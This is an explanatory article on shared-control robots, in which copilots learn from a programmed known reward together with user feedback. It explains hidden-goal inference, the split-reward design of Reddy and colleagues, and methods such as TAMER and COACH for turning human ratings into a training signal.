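# Learning from User Feedback Alongside Known Safety Rewards in Shared-Control Robots

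## Shared control when the robot does not know the user's aim

In shared autonomy, or shared control, a person's commands and a program's decisions jointly determine what one robot does. For example, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to land a quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors) on a square pad with its camera facing one of four objects in the room (a red chair, a grey chair, some white styrofoam boards or a door). The pilots had 30 seconds and could see only what the camera saw. It is hard for a person to point the camera while steering to an exact spot on the floor. A program has little trouble with the landing, because a motion-capture system reports where the drone and the pad are, but those measurements don't show which object the person wants to look at.

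The person in a shared-control system is called the user, or the pilot in flying tasks. The copilot is the program that adjusts or replaces the user's commands. The user's private information is anything the user knows that the copilot cannot sense, which here is the choice of object.

Several fields now use or test shared control. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review its use in rehabilitation, assistive robot arms and brain-computer interfaces, where the user's signals are noisy and vary from day to day and person to person. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable brain-computer interface whose copilot infers what the user intends and moves a cursor or a robotic arm. The copilot improved cursor control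 about fourfold for one participant with paraplegia, who could not complete the arm tasks without it, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). In surgical robotics, none of the evaluations reviewed in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) involved patients: 62% used phantoms and the rest used simulation or ex vivo tissue. About 70% of the reviewed studies concerned guiding the endoscope, often a looser arrangement than two parties steering one robot. In industry, the term can mean something looser still. Michael Perry, who sells humanoid robots for Persona AI, told 하 (2026), in *당분간 로봇 막히면 사람이 개입*, that shipyard robots will for now need a remote person to step in whenever they get stuck. Field trials are not due until 2027.

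### States, actions and rewards

The theory behind the drone's copilot comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving numerical scores. Such problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes.

A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. For the drone, it would include position, velocity, angle, angular velocity and horizontal distance to the pad. A complete description would also include the object the user wants to film. An action, a, is something the robot can do next. The drone had 18 actions, which combined each of six movements (left, right, forward, back, descend, hover) with a clockwise turn, a counter-clockwise turn or no turn. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after an action, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got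 there. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, such as "fly towards the pad, then descend".

The reward, R(s, a, s′), is a number that scores one step from state s to state s′. A designer might subtract points for distance from the pad and add a large bonus for landing with the right object in view. Since an action can pay off much later, the program maximises the discounted return, which adds up all future rewards and gives less weight to later ones:

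r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a landing bonus 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of its full size. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. "Descend" has a high action value when the drone hovers over the pad with the camera on the right object, and a low one when it hovers a metre to the side.

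All this assumes that the program can observe the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, it receives only observations that carry incomplete information about the state, so it must act on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. The drone's copilot has this problem because it can't observe the user's goal. Two flights can produce identical sensor readings but require opposite turns because one user wants to reach the door and the other wants to reach the red chair.

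### Predicting one goal and blending

Assistance for an imprecise operator is older than this formalism. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, trace it to Goertz's manipulators of 1963, which handled radioactive material and could turn a crank from rough operator inputs. Their own contribution was a common description of the many methods that had appeared since, which they named policy blending. The user's input asks for a next position U. The robot predicts the user's goal, works out the position P that it should move to on the way there, and executes a weighted average:

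(1 − w)U + wP

The user has full control when the weight w is 0, and the robot has full control when it is 1. Dragan and Srinivasa argued that w should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction of the user's goal. One of their measures of confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off distance. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.5 when the hand is 20 centimetres from the predicted cup and zero when it is half a metre away. The designer still has to decide how boldly the robot should act on that confidence. In their study, eight people steered an arm towards one of two objects. Bold assistance was preferable on hard tasks, but opinions were divided on easy ones. The journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concluded that w should also depend on the robot's confidence in the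 user and on the user's individual characteristics.

This formula is still in use. Farhadi and colleagues give the same weighted sum as a common formulation, and *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) does the same in words. *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's commands with the output of a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements.

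Blending towards a single predicted goal works poorly when several objects stand close together. No object is clearly the most likely goal, so the robot's confidence stays low and it withholds help in the cluttered scenes where steering is hardest.

### The goal as a hidden part of the state

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, closed this gap by treating shared control as a partially observable decision process. They write the state as a pair (x, g), where x is the robot's physical state and g is the user's goal, drawn from a finite list. The copilot measures x directly but never sees g, and moving the robot changes only x. The user's commands serve as observations that carry information about g, because someone who wants the cup tends to push the joystick differently from someone who wants the canteen.

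To infer the goal from the user's commands, the copilot needs a model p(u | x, g), the probability that a user with goal g gives command u in physical state x. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief b(g) after every command. Only the user's commands count as evidence. If the robot's own motion counted too, moving towards a likely goal would raise the estimated probability of that goal, which would make the robot move further towards it.

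Choosing the best action for a belief is intractable in general, so Javdani and colleagues used an approximation, hindsight optimization. The copilot computes an action value for each goal as though that goal were certain, and averages the results by probability:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a, u), summed over all goals g

This amounts to assuming that the robot will learn the true goal at the next step, so a copilot built this way never acts just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues considered that acceptable because users constantly give commands anyway and would probably find probing annoying.

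In this drone example, with invented numbers, each of the four objects has probability 0.25 before any command. At the present heading, a user who wants the door turns clockwise 70% of the time, and a user who wants any other object does so 10% of the time. A clockwise turn is worth 8 points more than holding the heading if the door is the target, and 4 points less if it is not. At the start the turn is worth 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 4 = −1, so the copilot holds the heading. One clockwise command raises the door's probability to 0.7. The turn is then worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.4, so the copilot helps with it. Flying towards the pad is good under all four goals, so the copilot can do that from the start, before it knows where the camera should point, whereas predict-then-blend would have waited because it works with a single goal.

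The paper states its objective as a cost to minimise, which is a reward with the sign reversed. It adds a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the user's command and the executed action. It includes this penalty because earlier work had found that users like to keep control.

Hindsight optimization did not fully satisfy users. Ten people with robotics experience used joysticks to make an arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They finished faster with hindsight optimization than with blending (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021). But when they rated their preference from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimization, the average was 2.9. With ten people, this preference for blending was not statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what Javdani and colleagues had expected. One participant who preferred blending sometimes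 pushed against the assistance because the arm was reaching for the right object in the wrong way, a problem that would have remained even if the copilot had known the true goal. A user's private information can therefore include more than which goal they want.

### Three things the model has to have

The hidden-goal model needs known dynamics, a known set of possible goals, and a known model of how users act given a goal. These assumptions are reasonable for a well-calibrated arm and a table with three objects, but Reddy and colleagues objected that they do not hold in many real tasks.

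The action values depend on a model of the dynamics, which predicts where each action leads. When a drone flies through the draught from an open door, it stops moving as the model's equations predict, and values computed from those equations lead to the wrong corrections. One could fit a better model, but Reddy and colleagues point out that an accurate model of the dynamics can be harder to obtain than a policy that performs the task.

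The list of goals fails when a user wants something that is not on it. Suppose the pilot wants to watch the gap between the grey chair and the door, to see anyone who comes in and sits down. The copilot uses Bayes' rule to divide all of the probability among the four listed objects, so it may become confident about one of them and turn the camera away from the gap. The pilot could recognise a good view at a glance but might struggle to define one in advance. *Shared Autonomy in Unprepared Environments*, an undated research overview from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, adds that the set of goals may be very large or change over time, and that goal inference tends to work only once the user is close to the goal, when there is less left to help with.

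Errors in the model of the user are harder to deal with, because people err systematically. A pilot with slow reactions keeps turning for a moment after the red chair comes into view. The copilot's model doesn't account for slow reactions, so the copilot takes the extra turning as evidence that the pilot wants the door, which is further round. Random slips would tend to cancel out over many commands, but this error is always in the same direction. Assistance also changes what people do. Some participants in Javdani and colleagues' study learned to let the arm do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object, whereas the model assumed that users give commands as if there were no assistance. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave removing it to future work.

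Such conflicts still occur with better prediction. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) tested a navigation method that gives little help in open space and more when the robot nears an obstacle or a predicted goal. Participants reported that it sometimes overrode their commands, and 2.7% of runs ended unfinished as a result. At that rate, a wheelchair user who makes twenty trips a day would have an unfinished trip about every other day. In a survey of ways to infer intent, Farhadi and colleagues find that probabilistic methods depend heavily on the accuracy of their models and priors, and that networks trained on data perform poorly on intentions outside the training set.

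### Why the user stays in control after training

When a robot lacks a goal model, one option is to let people teach it by scoring its behaviour. Researchers were already doing this well before 2018, but mostly to produce robots that would then work alone. A robot that has learned from someone's approval how to stack plates can keep stacking them after that person leaves. As Reddy and colleagues explain, this approach suits tasks in which the robot can sense everything relevant and lacks only the reward function. Learning from demonstrations likewise requires a person during training but generally not afterwards.

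The drone's copilot will always need the pilot's input, because the experimenters picked the target object at random for every flight. Training can teach the copilot how to land and what this particular pilot's commands usually mean, but not which object is the target on the next flight. The pilot has to convey that through the controls each time.

Who makes the final decision during that time is a separate design choice. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) makes this choice explicit by keeping the Markov decision process but separating proposing an action from executing it. In the paper's example, a program suggests crossing a bridge, and the person accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the person's attention is low, the suggestion may lapse and a fallback takes over. The model assumes that the program can observe how attentive the person is, which is itself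 a demanding requirement.

Reddy and colleagues instead trained a copilot from rewards, without first giving it a model of the dynamics, a list of goals or a model of the user. The copilot treats the user's commands as one more sensor reading and learns from the rewards how to respond to them. The designers write part of the reward in advance, and only the user can supply the other part.

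## A reward with one known term and one observed term

Reddy and colleagues write the copilot's reward for a single step as a sum:

R(s, a, s′) = R_general(s, a, s′) + R_feedback(s, a, s′)

R_general is the known term. The designers write it as a formula, and the robot computes it after every step. If the formula subtracts one point for each metre between the drone and the landing pad, a drone 3 metres away loses 3 points, whoever is flying it.

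The feedback term, R_feedback, comes from the user. The paper labels it "unknown, but observed" because the robot has no formula for the term but observes some of its values. When a flight ends and the pilot presses a button to mark a success, the robot receives a number for that flight, say 100, and can learn from it. It cannot work out the number for a flight that nobody has flown. If the drone lands facing the door and the pilot presses the button, the robot still doesn't know what reward a landing facing the red chair would have received, or whether the next pilot will also reward a landing facing the door.

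The user's private information affects R_feedback but not R_general, so two pilots can finish in exactly the same position with only one of them satisfied. If the designers later double the penalty for distance from the pad, they can recompute the known term for every recorded flight, but they can't compute what a new pilot would have thought of those flights.

### Formulas, received values and inferred values

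In much of reinforcement learning, the program has a formula for the whole reward. A common test problem is *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on the Moon. The standard version is in Gymnasium, a public library of such problems. At every step, the lander gains or loses points according to its speed and its distance from the pad. It also loses points for tilting and for burning fuel (0.3 for each frame in which the main engine fires), and gains 10 for each leg that touches the ground. At the last step, it gains 100 points if it comes to rest, or loses 100 if it crashes or leaves the screen. The pad is always at the same coordinates, so the software can compute the whole reward without input from a person.

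A robot can also receive reward values without having a formula for them, as the drone does when someone presses the button. In *ASHA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) used such values to train an interface that lets people steer a simulated robot arm with their eyes. The user presses a button at the end of each attempt to mark it as a success (1) or a failure (0), and the interface receives no other reward during use. The labels can also come with recorded data, as when *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) trains a success score on recordings of people operating robots remotely, with each attempt labeled a success or a failure.

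When there is neither a formula nor a button press, the robot has to infer what the user values from how the user steers. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) does this with a Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose better commands more often but don't always choose the best one. The probability that a user with goal θ gives command a in state s is proportional to

exp(β · R(a, s, θ))

Here R is the distance by which the command brings the robot closer to θ, minus a penalty for effort, and β sets how reliably the user picks good commands. Suppose a cup is to the left of the robot's hand and a canteen is to the right. The user can leave the hand still or move it 5 centimetres either way, with an effort penalty of 1 for moving. A move to the left scores 4 for someone who wants the cup and −6 for someone who wants the canteen. At β = 0.2, the person who wants the cup is e², or about 7.4,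 times as likely to give that command as the person who wants the canteen. The designers still have to write a reward for each goal, and the robot infers only which goal applies.

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the program observes every reward, as *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, but a person giving feedback with a button may forget to press it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes a reward of zero from a reward the program did not see, which it marks with the symbol ⊥. If a pilot gets the view they wanted but forgets the button, a copilot that records zero will treat the landing as worthless. If it records ⊥ instead, it can leave the value unknown or estimate it with a learned reward model, as *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) does. Reddy and colleagues assume the simpler case, in which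 the robot can observe the feedback term as it acts.

### What the designers know about the user

The form of the feedback term depends on how much the designers know. Reddy and colleagues consider three settings, all with unknown dynamics.

In the Known-User-Policy setting, the copilot has a list of possible goals and a model of how a user with each goal behaves. The feedback term becomes R_feedback(s, a, s′; g), which is high when the new state s′ matches the goal g and zero otherwise. The only unknown in this formula is g, which the copilot infers from the user's commands using Bayes' rule. The user doesn't have to press a button to give feedback, but a wrong inference can go uncorrected. If the copilot infers that the user wants to face the door when they want to face the red chair, a landing that faces the door gets the full reward.

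The Known-Goal-Space setting keeps the list of goals and the same formula but has no model of the user. Bayes' rule needs such a model, so Reddy and colleagues instead train a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to predict the goal from the states and commands so far. The network learns from flights the user made without assistance. Designers don't have to assume how people behave, but they need to collect enough of these flights, with known goals, to train the network.

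The Min-Assumptions setting also drops the list. The robot has no formula for R_feedback and receives only its value, typically once at the end of a trial. Most of the 2018 experiments use this setting. It allows goals that are not on any list, such as the gap between the grey chair and the door, but the robot starts with much less information. With four listed objects and a known formula, the robot can compute sixteen values before take-off, one for facing each object under each goal. Without the list, it has none of these values and gets one number per flight.

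*Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input* (2025) infers the user's goal and then adds up weighted rewards for moving towards it, agreeing with the user's input and completing the task. It calls the agreement reward external feedback, but that reward comes from a formula that takes the user's commands as an input, not from a person judging the result. The reward is therefore a known term in the sense used here.

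### What the two terms contained in 2018

In Reddy and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander, two flags mark a landing site whose horizontal position changes randomly each episode. The pilot can see the flags. The copilot receives the lander's position, velocity and tilt, but not the site's location. R_general penalises speed and tilt, which are generally dangerous whatever the pilot intends. R_feedback gives a large reward for landing at the intended site and a large penalty for crashing or going out of bounds.

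In the drone task, R_general penalises distance from the landing pad. R_feedback gives a large reward for completing the task and a large penalty for a crash. Landing off the pad or flying out of bounds counts as a crash.

Distance from the landing site can therefore be a known term in one task but not in the other. The drone's copilot can compute it from the motion-capture data. In the 2018 game, only the pilot knows where the site is, so the copilot can't compute the distance without already knowing what it is supposed to learn from the pilot.

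In the drone flights, the user did not generate R_feedback, although Reddy and colleagues call it user-generated. Motion tracking checked whether the drone was on the pad, and the experimenter pressed a button at the end of the flight to confirm that the camera was on the right object. In the experiments with simulated pilots (programs that stand in for human users), software judged the landing. These experiments can show that a copilot learns from a reward that depends on something it can't sense, but not how accurately or consistently pilots would score their own flights.

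The split between the two terms also doesn't match a split between safety and preference, although Reddy and colleagues motivate the known term with the need to avoid collisions. The crash penalty is in R_feedback in both tasks, even though hardly any pilot wants to crash and software can detect a crash without help. The drone's known term has little to do with safety, since it adds no penalty when the drone passes within a few centimetres of someone's head on the way to the pad.

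In practice, the two terms differed mostly in timing. A reward is dense if it arrives at nearly every step and sparse if it arrives rarely. R_general was dense and used the same formula for every user, whereas R_feedback was normally sparse and arrived at the end of the trial. In one simulated experiment, however, Reddy and colleagues shaped R_feedback, which usually means adding intermediate rewards, to help a pilot that ignored gravity.

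Later work divides the reward differently. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, train a copilot to correct a person's commands while a robot arm meshes gears, threads a nut or inserts a peg, with clearances under a millimetre. Their reward is R_general + R_success. The general term penalises termination and contact force, so more of the penalties related to damage are in the known term, where a reader would expect them. It also rewards lining a part up with its axis and holding the gripper upright. R_success is a sparse, task-specific signal.

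R_success comes from a test the designers can write themselves, which counts the peg as inserted when it reaches the bottom of the hole. Because no person has to supply this reward, Sha and colleagues can train the copilot wholly in simulation, with a simulated pilot that reuses commands from less than five minutes of recorded human operation. The designers couldn't write such a test if the goal were a camera view that only the pilot would recognise.

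*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek et al., 2021) uses a single function as the task reward for Lunar Lander. It penalises speed, tilt, fuel use and crashing, and rewards landing at the target. In one of the paper's methods, the copilot also loses λ points every time it overrides the pilot. A single function is enough for this task because the simulator can check whether the lander has reached the target.

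### An example with two landing sites

In this example, with invented numbers and no discounting, a drone can land at site A or site B. The rough flight to A incurs 40 points in known penalties, and the smooth flight to B incurs 10. Landing where the user wants earns 100 points from R_feedback, and landing at the other site earns nothing.

| Flight | Known term only | Total if the user wants A | Total if the user wants B |
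|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flight to A | −40 | 60 | −40 |
| Smooth flight to B | −10 | −10 | 90 |

The known term alone ranks B first for both users. This suits the user who wants B, but the user who wants A gets a flight that scores −10 instead of 60. Feedback reverses the ranking for the user who wants A, because the 100 points for a correct landing outweigh the rough flight's extra penalty of 30. If a correct landing earned only 20 points, the flight to A would total −20 and the flight to B would still total −10, so the copilot would score higher by taking this user to the wrong site. The reward for success therefore has to be large relative to the known penalties.

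Besides adding the two terms, the copilot has to learn which commands tend to come before a reward at A and which come before a reward at B. Suppose it ignores users' commands, and half of all users want A. A flight to A is then worth 10 on average (half of 100, minus 40) and a flight to B is worth 40, so the copilot takes everyone to B.

The example also shows that a known term can affect some users more than others even when it is the same for everyone. Its penalty for rough flying falls mainly on people who want to go to A, who may not mind a rough flight. Something similar may have happened in Lunar Lander, where participants found the copilot too aggressive in stabilising the lander, which slowed the descent. Penalties on speed and tilt would encourage that behaviour, though Reddy and colleagues don't attribute the complaint to those penalties.

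### Why keep a known term that can be wrong

Reddy and colleagues split the reward for two reasons, both related to training efficiency. The first is that dense rewards help early on. An untrained copilot seldom lands where the pilot wants, so it would receive almost only failure signals from the feedback term, with little to distinguish one from another. The known term distinguishes a fast, tumbling descent from a slow, level one at every step. In the two-site example, a copilot can learn that rough flying lowers its reward long before it has satisfied any pilot.

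The known term can supply far more values than the feedback term. A Lunar Lander episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and each participant in the human study flew 30 episodes with the copilot. Over those episodes, the known term could supply up to 30,000 values per person, and the feedback term at most 30 final scores.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) provides some evidence for this reason. Its designers wrote the full reward, with terms for making progress towards the goal, avoiding hazards, preserving the user's agency and avoiding unnecessary help. When the researchers removed one term at a time, removing the collision term hurt early learning, but performance eventually recovered. Removing the progress term hurt performance the most. That term depends on the goal, so designers can't write it into R_general when the goal is private.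 A known term can therefore speed up learning, but it may have to leave out the most useful part of the reward.

The other reason is that R_general needs no user, so the copilot can be pretrained in simulation and the user's time goes into adjusting a copilot that already has some skill. Reddy and colleagues did this before both of their human studies. Their simulated drone was a point mass that had perfect sensors, followed commands exactly and was subject to no outside forces. Each flight had a random target heading, which replaced a pilot's choice of object and was not given to the copilot. Because the simulator sets the heading, it can also check whether the drone ends up facing that way, so pretraining can include a substitute for the user's feedback.

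Reddy and colleagues also trained a copilot without a pilot, then paired it with several simulated pilots in Lunar Lander. One of these, LaggyPilot, flies optimally except that it repeats its previous action with probability 0.85, like a person with slow reactions. LaggyPilot succeeded in 29% of 100 episodes with this copilot and in 31% with one trained alongside it. Reddy and colleagues conclude that pretraining without a pilot can save people time.

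Training the copilot alone worked much less well for the other two simulated pilots. NoisyPilot, which takes a random action 30% of the time, succeeded in 4% of episodes with the copilot that had trained alone, compared with 21% after joint training. SensorPilot fires the side thrusters towards the site but ignores gravity and never uses the main engine. Its success rates were 2% and 46% respectively. Training alone was therefore a good substitute for joint training for only one of the three pilots, and a real user may resemble any of them or none.

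Pretraining also needs a simulator and a good known term, and in an April 2018 article Reddy and colleagues acknowledged that neither is always available. It is hard to build a faithful simulator or to write a detailed reward that holds for every user. The two-site example shows why the reward is hard to write, because each detail the designers add gives the copilot more to learn from but may also count against something a particular user wants.

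Chen and colleagues, three of whom wrote the 2018 paper, later used written rewards and user feedback in sequence instead of adding them together. They note that training an interface from sparse feedback alone typically takes many hours of a person's time, partly because the program has to learn to control the robot and interpret the user at the same time. Their robot therefore first practises a range of tasks without the user, such as flipping various light switches, with a written reward for each. Once the user takes over, the reward comes only from button presses. In their study, the interface learned to interpret eye gaze in under ten minutes of this second stage. However, the designers have to know roughly which tasks the user might want, which brings back part of the assumption that the Min-Assumptions setting had removed.

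Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, drop the feedback term instead. They object that giving feedback after every episode may be tiring or infeasible, and that the 2018 copilot needs more training for each new task. Their copilot adds a correction to the user's command, and learns to make that correction as small as possible while keeping the expected return from R_general above a threshold. Without the preference for small corrections, a copilot trained only on the known term could avoid collisions by cancelling every command and standing still.

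In the two-site example, a threshold of −50 would let the user who wants A fly there without correction, since that flight returns −40. A threshold of −20 would rule out that flight, and if the copilot had no smoother route to A, it would have to steer this user to B. Schaff and Walter's copilot needs no judgment from the user about where to land, but the designers have to choose a threshold that still lets the user reach their destination.

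## How user feedback is collected and added to a programmed reward

Schaff and Walter dropped the feedback term partly because giving feedback after every trial may tire the user. The kind of feedback affects both how much effort the user makes and what the copilot can learn. People may press buttons, grab the controls or choose between two videos, so designers need a rule that turns each of these into a number the copilot can use.

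### From a button press to a number

The simplest feedback is a single mark of success or failure at the end of each trial, as in the studies by Chen and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues. A drone that lands with the red chair just outside the picture gets the same score as one that lands facing the opposite wall, so the copilot can't learn from the score that the first landing was nearly right.

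Users can also rate the robot while it moves. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) gave the trainer one button for approval and one for disapproval, and treated several presses as a stronger opinion. Each rating becomes a positive or negative number. A trainer may give dozens of ratings in a trial or none, and silence is hard to interpret because the trainer may be content, undecided or looking elsewhere.

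A correction takes the user more work because they have to show the robot a better action. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that crosses a room containing vases while a person watches and intervenes whenever it does something unacceptable. The program assigns no penalty to the person's action and a penalty of 10 to every other action in that situation. So if the person steers left around a vase, the program penalises steering right, even if there was plenty of room on that side. In a more detailed version, the person also says how bad the robot's action was, and a mild problem gets a penalty of 5.

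*X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler correction in a program that types for people who cannot use a keyboard. A word scores 0 if the user deletes it and 1 if the user leaves it. People delete wrong words anyway, so this feedback takes no extra effort. Takeovers in shared control are harder to interpret because the user gives commands constantly. A pilot who pushes right while the copilot turns left may be rejecting the turn or may not have noticed it yet.

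In a comparison, the user watches two recordings and picks the better one. Each choice only ranks the two recordings, so a program needs many choices to fit a reward model. A single choice doesn't show how much better one recording was or whether either was good. In Anand and Saisubramanian's smaller version, the person picks the safer of two actions. If both would break a vase, the person picks one at random, and the program labels that action acceptable.

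### Which of 500 steps earned the score

Lunar Lander runs at 50 frames per second, so a trial of 500 steps lasts ten seconds. Suppose the feedback term is 0 at every step until the last, when the user marks the trial a success and the term is 100. The program then has to work out which of the 500 actions contributed to the success. This is called the credit assignment problem.

Discounting alone does not identify which actions mattered. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 100 points gives the last action 100 points of credit, but the first only 100 × 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.66. If the pilot settled the outcome at step 60 by using a side thruster to move towards the right site, that action gets about 1.2 points, while an unimportant engine burst just before touchdown gets almost 100. To learn that the thruster mattered, the program needs trials in which the pilot did something else at that point,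 and those trials will also differ in hundreds of other actions.

The known term penalises a tilt at the step where it happens, but it can't reward choosing the right site. The drone study had the same difficulty. Reddy and colleagues found that pilots with a copilot tended to turn the camera towards the target first and then leave the flying to the copilot, so the commands that revealed the pilot's private information came early in the flight, long before the button press that rewarded them.

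Ratings during the action arrive much sooner, though not immediately. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, call the delay trivial, and it is short compared with their example of a chess program that gets no reward until the game ends. But in Lunar Lander, a person who takes half a second to press a button is 25 steps late. If the lander has switched from its left thruster to its right thruster by then, praise meant for the left thruster goes to the right thruster.

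In fast tasks, Knox and Stone's early programs spread each rating over a short window of recent steps, with a weight for each step. By 2012, their programs instead gave each step one label, computed from all the ratings that might refer to it. Both methods assign some of the praise to neighbouring steps that didn't contribute to the good result.

### Reward or judgement

Suppose a trainer presses the approval button, which gives +1, as the drone starts turning towards the red chair. The program can treat the +1 as a reward and add it to the drone's other rewards. It can also treat the +1 as a judgement by someone who has already considered where the turn will lead. The +1 is then more like an action value, which includes later rewards, so adding up several such judgements would count the same consequences more than once.

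Knox and Stone treated ratings as judgements when they designed TAMER, short for Teaching Agents Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how the trainer would rate action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted rating:

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

The algorithm doesn't sum rewards over time, so it can learn whether an early action was good without waiting for the trial to end.

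In 2009 Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris and on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The programmed reward in Mountain Car is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. Nineteen people trained programs for this task with TAMER. These programs soon drove reasonably well, but many programs that learned from the programmed reward overtook them after more episodes. Knox and Stone concluded that human feedback is informative but flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. They call the programmed reward flawless because it defines the task. The known safety reward in shared control doesn't fully define the task, because it leaves out what the user wants.

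TAMER also works best if the trainer's rating depends only on the situation and the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's ratings also depend on how the program currently behaves. They tracked the feedback people gave while watching good, average or bad policies, according to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021). For example, a trainer might praise a drone for landing half a metre off the pad on its first flight but criticise the same landing on its twentieth. Knox and Stone had expected some drift of this kind and advised giving recent ratings more weight.

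MacGlashan and colleagues built the dependence into their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats a rating as an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the program's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. In an invented example, an approach worth 50 points has an advantage of +10 when the drone's usual approach is worth 40. After the drone improves and its usual approach is worth 60, the 50-point approach has an advantage of −10. COACH makes an action more likely after a positive rating and less likely after a negative one.

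MacGlashan and colleagues report that when feedback depends on the policy in this way, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve. They used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues extended COACH to tasks in the video game Minecraft, where the program learned from raw pixels (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2019).

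Trainers don't say which kind of feedback they are giving, and may not know. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH with three kinds: feedback on the policy, feedback that acts as a reward, and feedback that measures the advantage. They found that COACH could behave suboptimally with all three, including the kind it was designed for, and they proved that a modified version converges with each.

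The difference matters for a copilot with a split reward because R_feedback is added to the programmed reward. If the user's ratings measure the advantage, the user will praise good landings less as they become normal, and the copilot will get less reward for the behaviour the user wanted.

### Adding ratings to the reward or using them to choose actions

In 2010, Knox and Stone compared eight ways of combining a trained ratings model, Ĥ, with a programmed reward. They tested them on Mountain Car, in at least 30 runs of 500 episodes each. To learn from the programmed reward, they used SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience. The ratings models came from two of the 19 trainers, the best one and one near the middle.

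Overall, the most effective method added the predicted rating to the action value only when choosing an action. The method that gave the learner the prediction as an extra input did worse than SARSA(λ) without human feedback. Knox and Stone suggest that this input affected the estimates for every situation at once, which can make learning unstable.

A 2012 follow-up study tested the four most successful methods and added a second task, cart pole, in which the program moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up. The weight β sets how much the ratings count.

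| Method | How the program uses Ĥ | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from R + βĤ instead of R | Better than SARSA(λ) alone | No significant effect |
| Q augmentation | Uses Q + βĤ both to choose and to learn | Better than SARSA(λ) alone | Better than SARSA(λ) alone, but behind the two methods below |
| Action biasing | Uses Q + βĤ only to choose | Among the best two | Among the best two |
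| Control sharing | Lets Ĥ choose the action with probability β | Among the best two | Among the best two |

The methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they changed the action values the program learned.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A drone hovers beside its pad and can either land, which ends the trial, or circle once and return to the same place. The programmed reward is +5 for landing and −0.1 for circling. The trainer likes both but prefers landing, rating it +2 and circling +1. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.99.

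With reward shaping, landing earns 5 + 2 = 7 points. Circling earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points each time, so circling forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90 points. The drone therefore never lands, although both the trainer and the programmed reward give landing more points than circling.

With action biasing, the drone learns its action values from the programmed reward only. Landing is worth 5, and circling once before landing is worth −0.1 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.85. When the drone chooses an action, the ratings raise these values to 7 and 5.85, so it lands. If the trainer later stops giving feedback, the drone still has accurate action values, whereas a drone trained with reward shaping has to unlearn the values that old praise inflated.

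Reddy and colleagues could reasonably add feedback to the reward because their user scores a trial only once, at the end. A copilot therefore can't collect the same approval repeatedly by circling. The score also describes an outcome rather than predicting one, so it is a reward in the ordinary sense. Anand and Saisubramanian add feedback to a programmed reward too, as a penalty learned from people's labels. The labels cover only immediate side effects, such as a broken vase, so adding the penalties doesn't count later consequences twice. Their designers program the task and people supply what the robot should avoid, which is the reverse of the 2018 paper's collision example.

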